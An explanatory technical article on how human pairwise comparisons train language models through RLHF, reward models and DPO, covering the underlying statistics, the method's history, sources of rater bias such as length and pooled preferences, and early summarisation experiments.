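# Human comparisons as a training signal for language models: strengths, biases and trade-offs

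## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution fitted to a very large body of writing. This fitting makes the model fluent and teaches it many facts, but it gives no special weight to good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model that faithfully reproduced human writing might repeat the misconception in half of its answers on the subject, which developers don't want.

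Developers need a way to show a model which of its possible answers they want. In RLHF, a person called a rater usually reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These comparisons are cheap to collect, and they can train a model to write better than its raters do. They also teach the model the raters' habits, including a preference for long answers, tidy formatting, a confident tone and agreement with what the user already thinks.

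When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that has to pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly, without human raters. They use human preferences for tasks where a program can't check the result. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

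Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" A person can help by writing a good answer, such as "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." This answer is called a demonstration, and developers train the model to imitate it by making that text more probable after the prompt.

The other way is for a rater to read two answers from the model and choose between them. If answer A is the sentence about soft and hard yolks and answer B is "Ten minutes," a rater who picks A has supplied one comparison. A comparison holds much less information than a written answer. It doesn't show why the rater preferred A, or whether A was any good, since both answers could be bad. But it takes only a few seconds, and the rater doesn't have to be able to write A.

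Comparisons were originally attractive because people can judge behaviour they can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots on tasks of this kind, such as steering a body with many joints and a very non-human shape. The gap is smaller for writing, because most raters can write something. Even so, Lambert holds that judging is much easier than writing, and that people can pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

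Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first tried asking people to score answers on an absolute scale, but found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Developers still collect scores, but Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs, each reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer, and keeps the scores as supplementary data.

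### From choices to scores

The standard pipeline trains a model on demonstrations first, then on comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the version used for InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions instead of merely continuing text, and it serves as the starting policy. A policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers.

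Next, the team sampled several answers from the model for each of about 33,000 prompts and had the contractors rank the answers. They then trained a reward model on these rankings. The reward model is a second network, built from the first by replacing its last layer. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The rankings don't include target scores, so the developers fit the scores to predict the contractors' choices. This requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

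The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. Then the chance that a rater chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the answer about soft and hard yolks scores 2.0 and "Ten minutes" scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of zero predicts an even split, a gap of two 88%. Only the gap counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would do just as well. Ouyang and colleagues settled the free choice of zero point by shifting all scores until the demonstrations averaged 0.

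To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss over the whole collection of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. In the egg example the loss is 0.31 if the rater did pick the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picked "Ten minutes", so a surprising choice pulls harder on the scores than an expected one. Imagine that 100 raters see this pair and 73 choose the first answer. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.0. Widening the gap to 2.0 would lower the loss on the 73 and raise it by more on the 27. What the gap records, then, is how lopsided the vote was, which need not match how much better the answer is.

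In practice, most pairs get one vote. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several raters, as a check on agreement. The reward model therefore has to generalise from one pair to similar ones, using whatever features of the text help to predict choices. Such features might include naming both yolks or having more words.

Ranking several answers at once reduces the work of collecting comparisons. A rater who reads a prompt and ranks three answers in effect makes three comparisons: first over second, first over third, and second over third. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs are far from independent, since each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass,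 matching the training pairs closely but doing worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this. Ziegler and colleagues had asked raters to pick only the best of four answers, which shows that the winner beat the other three but not how those three compare with each other.

### From scores to a new policy

Once the reward model is trained, it can take the raters' place. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small, bounded changes to the policy. Its reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

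Left to itself the process would drift into text that scores well and reads badly, because a reward model is only accurate on answers resembling those it was fitted to. So developers charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a weight β. The divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. If an answer goes from a probability of 1% to 50%, it has become 50 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for that answer is 0.39 points of score. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy where the scores are still valid and to preserve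 variety. In their style tasks, where raters judged only the style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives only our two egg answers, equally often. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives the better-liked answer 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A modest preference among raters can therefore become something the trained model nearly always follows, whatever they prefer, and experiments on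 optimisation have measured how much it amplifies biases.

### Best-of-n and direct preference optimisation

Two common shortcuts skip part of the pipeline. The first, best-of-n, skips the last stage, so the model itself does not change. Instead, the developers draw n answers from the model, score them with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. Each reply therefore takes as much computing as n ordinary replies. If the egg model gives its two answers equally often, best-of-4 returns the higher-scoring one 94% of the time, missing it only when all four draws are "Ten minutes". Raising n has much the same effect as lowering β.

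Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model instead. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the best policy and solved it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there the term cancels. What remains of the score is $s(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which developers can compute from the policy and its starting point, and the loss becomes

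$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward model's loss, with the score replaced by how much more probable training has made the answer. Before training, the policy is identical to its starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% for every pair. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. In experiments without that weighting, the model could degenerate.

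DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no new answers generated during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO. It also keeps the KL penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as built in through the reference model. Because DPO fits the same choices under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, removing the reward model does not remove the raters' quirks from the data.

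### Where the method came from

The statistical methods for learning from comparisons are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to place things on a scale when people can only say which of two has more of some quality. In his model, each thing makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the share of people who put one above the other shows how far apart the two are on average. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952, for ranking items from paired comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton note that it has long been used to rate skill and predict winners in board games and sports. In the closely related Elo system, used in chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the wider roots of RLHF to economics,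 philosophy and optimal control.

Researchers had trained agents on human rankings before 2017, mostly in small settings with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred, that the two were equal, or that they could not tell. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With about an hour of such feedback, the team trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a workable formula. To allow for error, they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. They kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, which stopped it from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward.

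Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue stories in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, using 5,000 comparisons for each style, and to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons. Text proved harder to judge than the backflips in earlier work. When choosing the best of four samples, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on sentiment and on one of the summarising tasks. They agreed with their hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summarising. Guessing would give 25%. Later work on summaries, and then InstructGPT, showed that raters often preferred the outputs of models trained this way to those of models trained by imitation alone.

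### What counts as a bias

Disagreement of that kind is partly noise, which is manageable because random errors tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate. Bias remains even when more comparisons are collected. Here, a property of answers biases the signal if it makes raters more likely to choose an answer without changing the quality that the developer wants. For example, the egg answer about soft and hard yolks could include a cheerful greeting, a remark that boiling eggs is easy, and a wish that the user enjoy breakfast, all without changing the information it gives. If 60 raters in 100 choose this version over the original, and the developer doesn't value the additions, then something in the additions biases the signal.

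This definition of bias only works if someone can assess quality independently of raters' choices. If quality were simply whatever raters prefer, every preference would be correct and no property could be a bias. Ziegler and colleagues saw this problem in their own evaluation. They called it "perilous" to judge a model with the same pool of raters that trained it, because success shows that the model fits the raters' judgements but not that those judgements capture what matters.

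Testing a model with new raters can reveal only some biases. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training raters did. This is good evidence that the model did not overfit to a few individuals, but it doesn't rule out a taste that most people share, since raters who all like long answers will agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues describe their models as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

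An outside standard might be an answer key, a specialist's careful review, or a test of whether the user's code now runs. Each covers only part of what a developer wants, and a poem may have no such standard. The standard can also change. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An answer that is very helpful with a harmful request would be good under the first instruction and bad under the second, so whether a preference for such answers is a bias depends on which instruction reflects what the developer wants.

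Length is the hardest property to pin down because longer answers often contain more useful information. The egg answer might gain a sentence explaining that the minutes count from when the water boils again and that cold water stops the cooking. Most cooks would be better served by this version, and a rater who prefers it may not care about length at all. Lambert shows a rater choosing a longer answer that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower over one that just says "Paris". It is unclear whether that is length bias, since the extra words may be useful to a schoolchild even if they are clutter for a crossword solver. Each added fact is also one more thing that could be wrong.

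It is also hard for an experimenter to change only an answer's length. Cutting words tends to remove content, while adding them brings in either new content or padding, which can change the tone. The wrapped egg answer was longer than the original but also friendlier, so raters who chose it might have been responding to its warmth. Researchers get closest with a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one property. Counting how often raters choose the longer answer gives much weaker evidence of length bias. If they chose it in 65% of pairs, there may be no bias, because the longer answers may have been better that often. An even split could hide a strong bias if the longer answers in that collection were mostly worse.

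## Theory: what a comparison can and cannot teach

Votes can leave it unclear why raters prefer an answer, so developers need good reasons to train on them. The four main arguments are that people can judge answers they couldn't write, that they compare answers more consistently than they score them, that a ranking of poor examples can point towards something better than any of them, and that raters see the model's own mistakes. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and collecting more votes can't fill some of the gaps in what votes record.

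### Judging and producing

Writing a good answer means searching among many possible ones, while judging means looking at one or two. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by testing one candidate after another, so the difference between the two tasks is the amount of searching. That amount is enormous for some puzzles, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large network.

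Memory and taste show a similar gap between recognising something and producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the examples of picking a name from a list when one can't recall it, and of recognising the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to reproduce it.

Search with an exact check eventually finds a correct answer, while a rater's opinion only improves the odds that an accepted draft is right. Suppose one draft in ten is right, and a rater accepts every right draft and one in five wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, the rater accepts 10 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 36% of the accepted drafts are right. If the rater can't see the errors and accepts everything, the share stays at 10%. If wrong drafts look more convincing than right ones, it falls below 10%.

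Judging an answer can even be harder than writing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that a writer needs only one correct answer, while a judge has to classify every borderline answer correctly. A cook who knows one safe way to store boiled eggs can write it down, but needs to understand what makes a method unsafe before judging an unfamiliar one.

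Language models seem to find judging easier too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. They judged steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. The rate of correct writing is easy to match, however, because a model could do so by calling every step correct.

The same idea may explain why reward models are useful. Training a policy against a reward model usually works better than fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does, even though the reward model contains no information that wasn't already in the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences and training finds the best fit at every stage.

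One proposed explanation is that a simple rule for judging can require a complicated rule for writing. "Prefer summaries that mention the main event" is a short rule, but a policy that follows it has to find the event and choose every word of the summary. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, so the reward model picks up the judging rule early. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best under some simple judging rule, a much smaller set than all policies.

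If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries, where the reward-model route normally won 10 to 12 percentage points more of the comparisons with reference summaries. With summaries of only two words, which are almost as simple to write as to judge, the advantage was about 1 point at most. There was no advantage when summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary to apply the score, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The results fit the explanation, though Swamy and colleagues present it as the hypothesis they failed to refute, and GPT-4o both wrote and judged the summaries in the two-word test.

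Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. A policy trained with DPO can also act as a judge, because the change in an answer's probability works as a score. It often judges worse than a separate reward model, and one proposed reason is that it has to learn to write correct answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues proved that it can learn to recognize them without learning to write them. With β = 1, for example, a correct answer can gain a one-point lead over wrong ones when its probability rises from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion, so the model judges correctly but still almost never writes that answer.

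Razin and colleagues confirmed that a model can judge answers well without being able to write them. They trained a model of 1 billion parameters to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other routes. It picked the right route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but couldn't produce a single correct route itself. They argue that DPO models judge poorly because they depend too much on particular words, so raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase. Judging may well be easier than writing, but that may not be why separate reward models work better.

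### Comparing and scoring

People use rating scales differently, so scores from different raters can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose a strict rater would give the egg answer about both yolks 5 out of 10 and "Ten minutes" 3, while a generous rater would give them 8 and 6. If the strict rater scores the better answer and the generous rater scores the worse one, the worse one wins by 6 to 5. When one rater compares both, the same strictness applies to each answer and doesn't affect which one wins. Choices do seem to hold less information than scores, since anyone can turn two scores into a ranking but not the reverse.

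Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the effect with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigning them either to enter numbers or to choose between two items. They converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors. For the tasks on taglines and search results, which had no correct answers, they counted how often people disagreed.

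| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
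| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and gave fewer errors in all seven tasks, but the benefit varied a lot. It was smallest for taglines, which are probably the closest to a chatbot's answers. No task asked people to choose between two long texts, which requires keeping both in mind.

Fewer errors don't by themselves make comparisons better than scores, because each comparison also holds less information. To compare the two methods, Shah and colleagues assumed that every item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus random noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and a comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$. They found that the remaining error depends on the number of items and judgements in the same way under both methods. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on the two noise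 levels and the range of true qualities, and collecting more data doesn't change this. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a rule of the same form.

The rule is hard to use directly because the bounds are loose. Even in the most favourable case, $\sigma_c^2$ must be more than 80 times $\sigma_o^2$ before the bounds guarantee that comparing works better. The typical error in a score would then be about nine times that in a comparison. Comparing may work better at much smaller ratios. Shah and colleagues advise developers to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

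They also estimated the true values for three of the tasks, using five people's answers at a time. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scoring in all three. For city distances, comparisons also had about half the squared error of scoring (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had similar error rates, scoring had a slightly lower squared error (0.350 against 0.358).

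### Learning beyond the best example

A model that imitates demonstrations perfectly writes as well as the people who supplied them, and repeats their mistakes. A ranking can help a model surpass the answers being ranked, because a reward model can infer from it what makes an answer better. Suppose a rater puts "Ten minutes" last, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk" in the middle and the answer about both yolks first. The reward model could learn that answers improve as they cover more of what a cook might want. It would then give an even higher score to an answer that also allows for eggs straight from the fridge, although the rater never saw such an answer.

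Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this idea on simulated robots and eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 recordings of a program at different stages of learning to play and ranked them from worst to best. They hid the game's own score and fitted a reward to the screen images so that higher-ranked recordings got higher total reward, using the same logistic loss that developers use for language reward models. They then trained a new player to maximise the learned reward.

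The new player beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, while the best recording scored 32. A method that only imitated the recordings scored below the average recording in every game.

A trend learned from poor examples may not hold for better ones. In the game Hero, the new player scored zero, although the best recording had reached 13,235 points. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that nobody clearly won or lost. Our ranked answers about eggs carry the same risk because each better answer is also longer than the one below it. A reward model could just as well learn that longer answers are better.

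The method can learn from a ranking that contains some errors. When Brown and colleagues randomly swapped recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the method tolerated about 15% wrong pairs. In another test, Mechanical Turk workers ranked the Atari recordings, and their choices matched the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs. The player trained on their rankings still outperformed the recorded one in five of the eight games. Random errors weaken the training signal without changing which behaviour it favours, but a bias shared by all the workers, such as a preference for longer games, would have made the ranking favour different behaviour.

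### Correcting the model's own mistakes

Demonstrations may never show the mistakes that a model makes, because people don't make them. Suppose a model often adds that boiled eggs keep for two months in the fridge, and no demonstration contains this claim. Imitation makes the claim less probable only indirectly, by making the demonstrated text more probable, which also makes good answers that nobody wrote less probable. A rater who sees the claim in one of two answers, knows it's false and picks the other answer provides evidence against it. But this evidence counts against the whole answer, and it takes more comparisons to show which sentence was the problem.

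Another version of this argument comes from robotics. A car trained to copy a careful driver has no examples of how to get back onto the road. A small error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes a larger one. The usual remedy is to let the learner make mistakes and practise recovering from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, because a model can't delete a false sentence once it has written it. Their objection is weaker for models that draft and revise their reasoning before they answer.

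The benefit also depends on whether human raters or an existing reward model judges the new answers. Raters' choices provide new evidence about the language model's latest mistakes. The reward model can score the same answers much more cheaply, but it was trained only on older comparisons, which may not include those mistakes. This is one reason to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots.

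### How much a vote tells

If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, finding out which is better supplies one bit of information. No comparison can carry more than this, and mistakes reduce it. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose that two raters judge independently and that each picks the better answer with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

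$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. The information in one label is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing it:

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}.$$

If three such raters vote on the same pair, the majority is right 93% of the time. If raters agree only 60% of the time, each is right 72% of the time and a label carries 0.15 bits of information.

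A demonstration can provide far more information than a comparison. If a model assigned the demonstration a probability of one in a thousand, seeing it provides about 10 bits, though many of these may concern wording that the developer doesn't care about.

The figure of 0.36 bits depends on strong assumptions, including that raters are usually right and that their mistakes are independent. The equation has a second solution, $p \approx 0.16$, in which both raters are usually wrong, and the agreement rate alone can't rule it out. Mistakes are also not independent if raters share a taste, such as one for long answers. If length alone decided every choice, the labels would give no more information about accuracy than a word count.

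A vote also doesn't record the rater's reasons or how much better the chosen answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same three prompts. The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins by two votes to one, although its improvements are worth only 0.4 units in total. The paper proves that no training method that uses only such votes can always find the most preferred model among those it could produce.

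The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the gap between two answers from the share of votes each one gets, but a lopsided vote shows only that raters could easily tell which answer they preferred. Almost everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Both pairs would get similar gaps in score, even though the difference in medical advice matters far more. Most pairs also get only one vote, which is too few to estimate a share.

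Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Raters still compare two answers directly, so the method keeps some of the advantage that comparisons have over separate scores. Five raters made more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary choice. They didn't spend real money, so the amounts show only what they said they would pay.

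### What more votes cannot settle

Collecting more votes reduces random error, but votes determine only the gap between two answers' scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that this holds separately for each prompt, so a reward model can replace $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + b(x)$, where $b$ is any function of the prompt alone, and fit the votes equally well. This doesn't change the ideal policy, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. But it means votes can't show whether an answer to a question about eggs is better than an answer to a question about taxes.

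Multiplying the scores by a constant can change training even when the predicted votes stay the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats each answer as having an average score and a spread around it, and proves that votes can't determine both. For example, average scores of 2 and 1 with a spread of 1 predict the same votes as 20 and 10 with a spread of 10. The usual Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity by assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. The scale matters in training because, at a fixed β, a gap of 10 pushes the policy ten times as hard as a gap of 1. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies. Labels for whether each answer meets each of two fixed standards would determine both the average and the spread.

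For biases, the most serious gap concerns properties that always occur together. Suppose that in every pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. Let a reward model add $a$ points for being more accurate and $b$ points for being longer, so that the gap in every pair is $a + b$. If 88% of raters choose the accurate, longer answer, the best fit is $a + b = 2$. The votes don't show how to divide the two points:

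| Points for accuracy | Points for length | Predicted vote for accurate and long over inaccurate and short | Predicted vote for accurate and short over inaccurate and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three reward models fit the data equally well, whether it contains a hundred votes or a billion. But their scores differ completely for a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one, and the policy may produce such answers as soon as training begins. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that a property that doesn't affect quality can look exactly like one that does.

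In real data the link is rarely perfect, so the votes contain some evidence, but only the pairs that break the pattern can separate the two causes. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons break it, only 100 votes help to separate the causes. Developers would learn more by creating pairs for this purpose, such as counterfactual pairs that differ in length but contain the same facts.

The way developers collect prompts can also create misleading correlations in the data. Chatbot users often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model that has no information about who is asking may learn that jargon suits these questions, and reward the same answer when a worried patient asks. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between the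 type of question and the type of rater, but some raters would then have to judge answers they don't understand.

### Pooling raters with different tastes

Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what this model learns when raters differ. If data is unlimited and every pair of answers comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes that an answer wins against each of the others. Borda count is a well-known voting rule, so developers who pool votes are in effect using that rule to combine raters' preferences.

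The highest-scoring answer can differ from the one most raters prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a terse egg answer to a full one, and the full one to a rambling one. The other 40 prefer full to rambling and rambling to terse. The terse answer wins 60% of votes against each rival. The full answer wins 40% against terse and 100% against rambling, so it gets the highest score, with an average of 70%. Without the rambling answer, the terse one would win. An answer's score therefore depends on which other answers developers happened to include.

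Raters can also exploit the rule. If the sixty who like terse answers pretend to prefer the rambling answer to the full one, the full answer's average drops from 70% to 40% and the terse answer comes first.

Pooling also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, including on Pell Grants, which help low-income US students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of utility because they find this information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% each gain 50 units. Mentioning the grants benefits users by 9.2 units on average, but 80% of them prefer answers that omit the grants, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

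If the differences between raters behave like random noise, with the same distribution for every answer, the learned scores rank answers in the same order as average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this order from comparisons alone. They also note that giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

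Sometimes no set of scores can describe the pooled votes. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as terse, full, rambling; full, rambling, terse; and rambling, terse, full. Two-thirds of raters then prefer terse to full, two-thirds prefer full to rambling, and two-thirds prefer rambling to terse. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calls the person whose tastes would best explain such pooled votes a "mythical user", who may resemble no real user.

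Raters with identical tastes can still produce a mixture of preferences if they follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgments. A model trained on both sets, without information about which instruction each rater had followed, did so 25.1% of the time.

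Developers can't tell from ordinary votes why raters disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split has at least three possible causes. Every rater may be guessing, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or the form may force raters with no preference to pick one. The best response is to collect more votes in the first case, give different users different answers in the second, and leave the pair out and ask for more information in the third.

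Asking the same rater twice reveals a firm split, because each rater repeats the same choice while different raters disagree half the time. It doesn't separate guessing from having no preference, since both produce random answers, so raters also need an option to abstain. The analysis also assumes that raters with no preference are equally likely to choose either answer. If they tend to pick the longer one instead, the votes will show a preference for length that none of them holds.

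## Training experiments that set comparisons against demonstrations

People who favour comparisons tend to claim that a comparison costs less than a demonstration, that money spent on comparisons improves a model more than the same money spent on demonstrations, and that comparisons let a model write better than the people who supplied its examples. Each claim can be true without the others. The experiments that made the method standard, between 2020 and 2023, give good evidence that comparisons improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations. But almost all of them used both, so they give little evidence about what the same effort would have achieved if developers had put it into more or better demonstrations.

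### Summaries of Reddit posts

The first large test used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end long posts with a short summary of their own. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated these summaries as free demonstrations. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts, roughly two-thirds of them about relationships, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They held back about 5% of the posts and trained models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters to imitate the summaries of the rest.

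The team then collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. In the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, raters and researchers had often disagreed about what made a good summary. This time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. On one set of pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it to further train the 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameter models that had learned by imitation.

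Raters chose between a model's summary and the one the poster had written. They preferred the summary from the 1.3 billion parameter model trained with comparisons 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, was preferred 43% of the time. For the 6.7 billion parameter model trained with comparisons, the figure was about 70%. When raters scored summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave the top score for overall quality to 45% of this model's summaries, compared with 20% for the model of the same size trained only on demonstrations and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

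Some of this gain came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit. To estimate how much, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, the 6.7 billion parameter model's predicted win rate was about 65%, compared with about 70% before the adjustment. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-only model of the same size.

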